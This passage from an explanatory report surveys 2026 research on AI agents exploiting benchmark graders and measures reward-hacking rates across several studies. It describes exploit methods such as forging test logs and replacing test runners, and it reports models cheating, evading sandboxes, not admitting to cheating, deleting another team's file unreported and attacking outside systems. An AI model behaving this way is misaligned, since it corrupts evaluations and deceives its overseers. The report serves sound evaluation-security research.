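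An attacker's score on a benchmark is only a minimum, because a better attacker may score higher. The April exploit scored 73% on OSWorld, but in May BenchJack passed all 369 tasks.

### Why one repair is often not enough

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair each benchmark, using the exploit and the list of flaws as a guide. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits. BenchJack then audited the repaired benchmarks for new exploits.

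| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks passed by the first exploit | Tasks passed by a new exploit after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Several kinds of agent task | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 of 903 (15%) |
| FrontierSWE | Very long coding projects | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| NetArena | Network administration | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
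| OSWorld | Desktop software | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repairs | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 of 241 (95%) |
| WebArena | Website navigation | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 of 812 (6%) |

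The rate fell by more than half only on AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. The rate for SkillsBench stayed the same despite a little progress. Nine tasks went unexploited in the first audit only because their environments failed to load, and nine in the second because the repairs worked.

The repair to SWE-bench Verified rejected any patch containing certain kinds of configuration file and checked more strictly that each line in the log looked like a real test result. BenchJack got around the repair by having its code loaded another way. Banning certain files can't solve the problem, because the tests have to load the submitted code, which can then forge correctly formatted results.

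The repair of SWE-bench Pro cut off the network, made the working folder read-only, and moved the test-log parser outside the container. BenchJack still passed 171 tasks, all from Python projects, because the submission could influence the log. It passed none of the 465 tasks from projects in other languages.

Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where repair had worked well. After three rounds, BenchJack could pass fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on OSWorld or WebArena, where it found no further exploits. The same coding agent did both the attacking and the repairing, so a stronger or different attacker might still find one.

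The other six need a redesign, mostly because the agent and the grader share an environment. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the repaired harness put secret random markers around the test output so that the agent could not fake a report from outside. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the program that ran them, and the false results then appeared between the genuine markers. Wang and colleagues conclude that repairs tend to hold when the grader reads data from a different user, process or container than the agent's.

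Separation does not always help, as MLE-bench shows. Its repair removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the test items still carried identifiers that matched rows in public, labelled data. The benchmark needs new or properly anonymised data, because changing the grading code cannot fix this problem.

### How far separation and repeated repair can go

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect of separating the grader. The experiment moved the grading of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate sandbox and copied across only the agent's expected output. One instance of GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, then attacked each task while another instance repaired it, for up to 15 rounds. Stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks, which is a better test than having an auditor check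 its own repairs.

The stronger models attacked under three conditions: without help, with hints about publicly known exploits, and with access to the grader's code. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attack attempts that succeeded and its pass rate when it tried to do the tasks normally.

| State of the tasks | No help | Hints about known exploits | Grader's code visible | Normal attempts |
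|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grader separated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separated and repaired | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Grading in a separate sandbox stopped most of the known exploits but did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the grader's code. That attacker could look for mistakes in the checks or in the choice of files to copy into the sandbox. In one software-repair task, the sandbox at first received the whole project folder, so the agent's tests could still replace the genuine ones.

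Repeated repair helped with such cases, but it depended on separating the agent from the grader. When Zeng and colleagues ran the repair rounds with the two still sharing an environment, 82.0% of the hinted attacks and 92.8% of the attacks with visible code succeeded. A redesign therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for benchmarks like Terminal-Bench. The last row of the table is still a poor result if the attacker is well informed, as SplitBench assumes.

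Repairs can also make a grader reject honest solutions. A grader that rejects everything can't be exploited, so Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed and a fresh attempt at the task succeeded. Without these checks and a review of each patch, Opus 5's pass rate on normal attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

### Checklists, and what one changed in CVE-Bench

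Benchmark designers can find many of these flaws before release. Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no items in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, input handling, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh covers deliberately attacking the whole pipeline and having reviewers consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input to the scorer. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits empty answers, because any task on which it scores above zero has a grading flaw.

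The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) is older and broader. It covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure, and *outcome validity*, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by the checklist's developers, reports severe problems in eight of ten popular benchmarks, some of which misestimated agents' performance by up to 100%. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests. In another case, the grader marked correct actions as wrong because a website had changed. ABC covers errors that make agents look worse as well as better, while the Agent-Eval Checklist concentrates on exploits.

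Some of ABC's developers applied it to their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack copies of real web applications with known security flaws. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two main corrections.

The first concerned three tasks in which the agent must trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server. In pilot runs, an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept succeeding at a complicated task of this type. The developers investigated and found that the agent was contacting the server directly. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

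The second correction affected nine tasks in which the agent had to attack a database by making it pause. The original grader only checked the database's log for a pause instruction, so an agent could pass by placing the instruction in a part of the query that never ran. The new version requires the agent to extract particular data. Success rates fell by up to 32.5% after the change. Some of this fall may have occurred because the new task is harder, since an agent that could make the database pause but not extract the data would have passed the old version and failed the new one.

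CVE-Bench is a small example, but it provides evidence that the Berkeley audits lack. An ordinary agent took the server shortcut in a pilot run, and closing the loophole lowered the scores. The developers found the loophole because a weak agent was doing well on a hard task.

### Terminal Wrench

BenchJack could study a benchmark's grading code before attacking it. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks but no access to the grader's code, and told them to look for ways to pass without solving the tasks as intended. The agents attacked 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks of command-line work, in more than 40,000 runs. These runs identified 395 candidates for tasks that could be passed this way. After further attacks, automatic classification and manual spot checks, 331 remained, or about 18% of the tasks attacked.

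The share of tasks that could be passed without doing them ranged from 12.9% for OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24.0% for Terminal-Bench Pro, and was 15.7% (14 of 89 tasks) for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The dataset contains 3,632 runs with confirmed exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 2,352 honest runs for comparison.

Much of what Terminal Wrench counts is the result of tests that don't check whether the task was done, rather than of tampering. Most of the exploits did not interfere with the grader. In 2,243 of the runs, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Only 428 runs involved replacing or altering system programs, and 529 involved reading the grader's code or the answers (a run can belong to several categories).

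The models also responded differently to the instruction to cheat. In the final round of attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,495 exploits and solved the task legitimately in only 38 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,119 exploits and 1,027 legitimate solutions. So a count of exploitable tasks depends partly on how willing and able the attacking models are to cheat.

The answer also depends on how researchers count exploitable tasks. Two follow-up papers by overlapping teams give different totals for what appears to be the same set of attacks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, count 323 exploitable tasks, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (15%). Zeng and colleagues count 409, including 47 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%). The original paper and both follow-ups report 3,632 successful exploit runs, so the difference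 probably comes from how they assigned runs to tasks rather than from new attacks.

BenchJack's near-perfect result on Terminal-Bench is consistent with both figures, because BenchJack attacked infrastructure that all the tasks share, whereas the exploits in Terminal Wrench are specific to each task. A benchmark can have both problems, and task-specific exploits take longer to fix. For example, one Terminal Wrench task requires the agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents found three independent ways to fake this, so closing one leaves the other two open.

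Zhong and colleagues found that an earlier version of the repair loop worked better when tasks shared a grader. The KernelBench tasks they used, in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors, share one grader, so a repair made for one task could protect the rest. The success rate of known exploits there fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests, it fell only from 50% to 39%.

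### What an audit shows about scores already published

One could object that these exploits are crude, that the researchers went looking for them, and that models with published scores may never have used them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown frontier models using the exploits in normal evaluations, and that a model might find some of them hard to create.

Simple exploits are still a concern because agents can discover them more easily. The attackers' knowledge is a better reason to doubt that agents would find these exploits in an ordinary evaluation. On one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues found that attackers twice discovered a way to distort the speed measurement when they could read the grader, but never in 49 attempts without that access. An agent in an ordinary evaluation usually cannot read the grader during the run, though it may have seen a public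 benchmark's code in training. Nobody tells it to cheat, either. Terminal Wrench doesn't let attackers read the grader but still tells them to cheat, so it too measures what agents can do when asked.

An audit proves that a system can get a certain score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A high score on that benchmark is then weak evidence of ability on its own, and anyone relying on it also needs evidence about the runs that produced it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three things this evidence must establish: that the run was exposed to a flaw, that the agent used it, and that this changed the score. BenchJack establishes only the first. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes scanning a benchmark, which identifies the available exploits, from examining runs, which reveals the ones models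 used.

On most of these benchmarks, a middling score makes it unlikely that a model used one of BenchJack's exploits on every task, because that would have brought its score close to 100%. The model may still have used exploits on some tasks. Wang and colleagues cite the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, which reportedly got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from the projects' version history.

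Researchers can also recheck the work that earned a score. *TestJack* (2026) does this for coding benchmarks by generating new tests for requirements that each accepted solution may have violated. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), this method refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. That figure includes honest mistakes that the original tests missed as well as deliberate shortcuts, so it does not measure manipulation alone.

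Published scores can also be too low. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026. A security audit of the grader would not have shown whether a given model's score was too high or too low, or by how much.

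Audits also go out of date. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, so the rates found for version 2.0 do not carry over to it. The revision also does not correct the scores that models earned on the old version. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Without records of the run, it is usually impossible to tell whether an agent used an exploit to earn an older score.

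## How often do AI models manipulate their own evaluations?

Researchers have to examine ordinary runs to learn what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. Groups that did this in 2025 and 2026 reported cheating rates from 0.1% to more than 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted and which tasks they used, but models also differ considerably on the same test.

### The first counts, in 2025

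METR published one of the earliest counts of reward hacking in June 2025. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found it in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's general set of tasks, and in over 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Changing the tasks thus changed METR's measured rate more than fortyfold. OpenAI's o3 cheated especially often on RE-Bench, and Thaman notes that METR also saw behaviour resembling reward hacking in a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

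METR then tried asking o3 not to cheat. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With the original prompt, o3 cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when it included a long appeal to the needs of Alzheimer's researchers. All of these rates are multiples of five, which suggests that METR made few runs with each wording, so the rise to 95% may well be due to chance. Still, none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

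*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* found similar behavior in a one-week project on a single RE-Bench task, where o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the rate to three in ten.

Later in 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its past evaluation logs for cheating. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI used a language model to flag suspicious runs, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. The published rates include only these cases.

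| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs where cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

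NIST describes these figures as lower bounds. The rate on CVE-Bench was high partly because several models, including GPT-4o, found loopholes in particular tasks.

Failed attempts were much more common. Cybench consists of *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the agent must break into a system or analyse its files to find a secret string called the flag. CAISI checked whether 14 models had tried to guess flags from clues in the task description. All of them had, some in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. On SWE-bench Verified, models sometimes edited the tests, which had no effect because the harness restored the test files before grading. CAISI did not publish a rate of attempts, but it would have been far higher than 0.3%.

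### The AI Security Institute's study

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study that did count attempts. AISI defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and that aims at a shortcut or solution the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The tasks were again capture-the-flag exercises, which require hacking, so the rules have to specify which hacking is part of the task.

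A language model read each run in full, including the agent's reasoning where available, and flagged any cheating it found. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had identified. The monitor may still miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

All five models in the study tried to cheat in some runs, and nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

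- GPT-5.4: 14.1% (67 of 475 runs)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

If each model made 475 runs, each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction, and by more if runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. The order of the three OpenAI models could therefore be due to chance, though chance probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

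The companies' models also cheated in different ways. The GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the most searching. The Claude models more often got around their sandbox's restrictions. Mythos Preview also had many violations that fit none of AISI's named categories. Models often tried several methods, sometimes within one run, and did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

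More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including training meant to align it with human intentions. Five models from two companies is a small sample for this conclusion, but a strong effect of capability would probably have shown up.

These rates do not measure how much cheating inflated any score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

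### Dreadnode's study of instructions

The security company Dreadnode tested how much a written rule helps. Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. They excluded the 23 runs of Grok 4.20 under one prompt, because the model mostly stopped without doing anything, and analysed the remaining 1,495.

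The agents had a command line, Python and tools for searching the web. The three prompts differed as follows:

- The *baseline* prompt did not mention cheating.
- The *standard* prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately, and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the surrounding infrastructure.
- The *severe* prompt listed the forbidden actions in more detail, said that the evaluators were monitoring the run, and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag.

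A language model audited every run. It tended to miss cheating in transcripts with hundreds of messages, so a simple program also searched for patterns that suggested cheating. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that remained unresolved. The audit counted it as cheating when an agent looked for published solutions on the web, or for the flag or the evaluation's files inside its own sandbox. Agents were allowed to read about general techniques. Failed attempts to cheat counted the same as successful ones.

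With the baseline prompt, agents cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs. The standard prompt reduced this to 18.6% and the severe prompt to 8.5%, without lowering the number of tasks solved honestly. Twenty-one of the 22 models cheated at least once under the baseline prompt. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed every task. Sixteen models still tried to cheat at least once under the severe prompt, and eight passed a task in a run that involved cheating.

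The averages conceal very different responses:

| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.5% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | excluded | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

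Opus 4.8 had the highest cheating rate of any model when there was no rule, but it did not cheat under the strictest rule. Grok 4.20 accounted for 10 of the 43 runs with cheating under the severe prompt.

The evidence that instructions made any model cheat more is weaker. Kouremetis (2026), in a blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, wrote that the prompts backfired for four models, but the full paper attributes the increases to noise. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the paper estimates that two such sets of runs can differ by about 4 tasks out of 23 by chance. Gemini 3 Flash went from 7 tasks with cheating to 16 under the standard prompt, which is well outside that range. But with so many models, one large jump is less surprising, and this one was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It also coincided with unusually long sessions.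 The fall for Opus 4.8, from 15 tasks to none, is much harder to explain as chance.

Stricter prompts mainly reduced web searches for solutions. Between the baseline and severe prompts, the number of runs in which models searched for solutions fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which they probed the sandbox rose from 15 to 20, or from about 3% to 4% of all runs. Seven models probed the sandbox under the severe prompt but not under the baseline one. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have redirected some cheating, which seems plausible, though the numbers are small.

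The high baseline rate depends partly on what counts as cheating. The agents had a search tool and no rule against using it to find a solution. A competent person in a hacking competition would know not to do this, but a person doing a job would often be right to check whether somebody had already solved the problem. The baseline rate therefore measures how often a model fails to infer an unwritten rule, as well as how often it breaks one it understands. The 8.5% rate under the severe prompt is better evidence of rule-breaking. In seven of those runs, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then cheated anyway.

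The experiment cannot show why the severe prompt worked, because that prompt combined the detailed list, the warning about monitoring and the threat of failure. The list also named the kinds of cheating the audit looked for. An instruction might work less well against a shortcut its author had not thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* studies this question by planting detectable loopholes in tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them.

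### Three controlled experiments

On most benchmarks, researchers have to decide after a run whether the model cheated. Three other studies used tasks designed so that cheating would leave clear evidence.

#### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Agents could complete every task in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark honestly. The tasks cover processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. Thaman used fixed rules to search the log of each run for exploits. A check by hand of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false alarms and no missed cases.

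Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest rate, at 11.8%. In one task, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. The visible checker only tested whether the reported numbers were of the right type, so R1-Zero made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file as the trained model.

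R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 are useful to compare because they share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples of good answers. V3 cheated in only 0.6% of runs. This supports NIST's suspicion that models learn to cheat from rewards in training, but does not prove it, because the later training of the two models also differed in other ways.

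Thaman also made the tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, though the last two increases are too small to mean much individually. In another variant, each task needed the output of the previous one. Cheating rose sharply once these chains reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see, so the agent could no longer confirm its own work.

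Changes to the environment, including restricting file access, protecting the grader and verifying intermediate steps, reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate stayed almost unchanged, at about 83%.

#### RewardHackingAgents

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each task the agent could edit the training code and, in some conditions, the script that measured the result. A separate, untouched copy of that script supplied the true score.

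Agents given an ordinary instruction to improve the score tried to change the measurement in about half of the runs. None tried to train on the test data. When the experimenters computed the score with their untouched copy, the attempts no longer affected it, but running time increased by 25–31%.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about current frontier models. The experiment used TinyLlama, which is very small, and a version of Qwen, and it counted any edit to the measurement script as an attempt, whether or not the agent understood what the edit would do. Half of the runs also used one agent program and half used another, so a 50% rate for both models could mean that one program nearly always edited the script and the other almost never did. The experiment is more useful as a test of defences. Atinafu and Cohen wrote scripted attacks that both changed the measurement and read the test data.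 Protecting the measurement stopped only the tampering, blocking access to the test data stopped only the leak, and using both defences stopped both.

#### ImpossibleBench

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built ImpossibleBench (2025) by changing tasks from existing coding benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Any pass therefore proves that the agent took a shortcut, so no judge has to interpret the transcript.

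NIST reports that some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and that more capable models generally cheated more. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter wording in the instructions reduced the cheating rate from over 85% to as low as 1%.

That is surprising, because METR found that a plain request not to cheat had no visible effect on o3. Perhaps a rule's wording matters more than its presence. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a set of four test scenarios for OpenAI and Anthropic models, likewise found that behaviour was highly sensitive to the prompt. A sensible evaluator would state the rules precisely, since this takes almost no effort, but not rely on the model to follow them.

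### Gray Swan's December 2026 results

The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete "ordinary tasks". Gray Swan tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. It calculates the share of runs in which a model cheats in each scenario, then averages those shares. It keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

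The published rates include:

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon is from Gray Swan's own site. The others are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though the two at the bottom of the table did worse.

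Small differences near the top mean little. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not the gap between 4% and 50%.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than manipulating an evaluation. It includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A careless agent could do the same without trying to improve its score. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to how an agent might treat a user's instructions, but a less direct measure of how often it would corrupt a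 benchmark result.

### Why the rates differ so much

The main studies counted different events:

| Study | What it counted | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cheating that succeeded | Logs from each benchmark | 0.1–4.8% |
| AISI | Attempts | Runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| Dreadnode, baseline prompt | Attempts | Runs | 33.0% on average |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Exploits, including attempts to crash the grader | Runs | 0–13.9% |
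| RewardHackingAgents | Changes to the measurement script | Runs | About 50% |
| ImpossibleBench | Passes on impossible tasks | Runs | From 1% to over 85%, depending on instructions |
| Gray Swan | Cheating, broadly defined | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8–62.8% |

Cybench allows a closer comparison because both CAISI and Dreadnode used it. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of logs. Dreadnode's most quoted figure is that 37.1% of passes under the baseline prompt involved cheating, but that percentage excludes failed runs. The 78 passes that involved cheating were 15.4% of all 506 baseline runs.

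A roughly fiftyfold gap remains. Some of it is due to differences between the models, since CAISI's logs included many older ones, and only o3 and GPT-5 had succeeded in finding answers online. Dreadnode also gave its agents dedicated search tools, whereas CAISI's had to reach the web through the command line or Python. The two also counted cheating differently. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the run contained a search for the solution, even if the search had not supplied the answer, while CAISI counted only solutions that resulted from cheating. CAISI's figure is therefore closer to the number of wrong scores, and Dreadnode's is closer to the number of runs that an evaluator should distrust.

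Measuring cheating as a share of passing runs can also produce very high rates, even when a model tries to cheat no more often than before. In June 2026 the company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. That percentage would rise if a model got better at finding fixes but not at writing them, even if it searched no more often.

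Rules also affect how often models cheat. The AISI and Dreadnode studies had three models in common. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's runs and Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and both rates fall between the same model's rates under Dreadnode's standard and severe prompts. GPT-5.5's rate of 11.4% falls between its rates under Dreadnode's baseline and standard prompts. AISI's tasks came with rules, so the two studies agree fairly well when compared under similar conditions. But the order of the models isn't stable. Opus 4.7 cheated twice as often as GPT-5.5 in Dreadnode's runs without a rule, but slightly less often in AISI's runs.

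Internet access has a large effect because searching is easy. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, 96% of the cheating cases involved the web. The remaining behaviour, probing the sandbox, occurred in about 3% of runs, which is within the range Thaman found with no network. An evaluator who cuts off the network should therefore expect much less cheating, but still some.

Finally, agents cheat more when honest work is difficult, as they did on Thaman's harder tasks, where everything else was held fairly constant. A task with no solution is the extreme case, and evaluators can create one by accident. AISI misconfigured a task, and the agent, unable to solve it, tried to reach AISI's own systems. Cheating rates on impossible tasks do not predict behaviour on ordinary ones, but they are still relevant to frontier benchmarks because designers of those benchmarks choose tasks that current models mostly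 fail. Agents are most likely to take shortcuts on such tasks.

There is no single rate at which models cheat. To interpret a reported rate, a reader needs to know what was counted, out of what total, and whether the agent had a rule to follow, a network connection and a realistic chance of succeeding honestly.

### Have newer models largely stopped?

Gray Swan's results led to some optimistic headlines. Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are "far less likely to cheat", and asked whether this was the end of reward hacking.

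Those two companies have probably made some real improvement. Their models' lead over the others is too large to be noise, and because the scenarios are private, developers are unlikely to have trained on the test itself. But the claim does not extend to new models in general, and cheating seems to depend more on which company trained a model, and how, than on when it was trained. By version number, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are both newer than the Grok and Gemini models in Dreadnode's July study, and both cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs.

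The improvement is also hard to date, because researchers have rarely given the same test to successive generations of models. Results for Anthropic's Opus models illustrate the difficulty:

- Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks of the Reward Hacking Benchmark.
- Opus 4.6, according to Rogero, tried to in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a test that METR used in early 2026.
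- Opus 4.8 did so in 65.2% of Dreadnode's baseline runs, and in none under the severe prompt.
- Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

The four tests probably gave these models very different opportunities and reasons to cheat. That is a more likely explanation for the results than Anthropic solving the problem, losing the solution and finding it again within about a year. Someone who had seen only the first result could have wrongly concluded that reward hacking ended with Opus 4.5.

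OpenAI's recent history is another reason to be cautious about GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. If the 0.8% holds up on other tests, OpenAI has made remarkable progress in about five months.

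There is also no good evidence that cheating fades as models become more capable. Rogero collects conflicting findings. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among the GPT models. ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among the Claude models. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, more capable models cheated less. AISI and Dreadnode found no clear relationship. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models in eight varied settings and found that all of them exploited badly specified tasks. Grok 4 did so the most and the Claude models the least, which again suggests that training influences this behavior.

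Low rates on ordinary tasks may not carry over to harder ones. The two Claude models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks occasionally cheated on the harder versions, and Rogero notes that METR found something similar in 2026. Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary. A benchmark meant to find the limits of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to be much harder, and an evaluator can't assume the rate would stay at 0.8%.

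Whether agents work alone or in teams also affects how often they cheat. The Reward Hacking Benchmark and Dreadnode's study tested agents working alone, but developers increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated too.

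Labelling a cheat as rejected in the record offered little protection, as most agents still copied it. Agents also carried the habit over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These rates are probably higher than in a well-run evaluation, because the instruction practically invited agents to aim at the tests. But the comparison between agents that had and had not seen a cheat is still fair, and it means a low rate for a single agent may not hold for a team of the same agents.

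## What happened in 2026 when evaluated agents acted outside their tests?

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, an agent in a test at AISI tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agents in both cases were trying to pass their tests, and nobody had told them to attack outsiders.

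### How OpenAI set up its test

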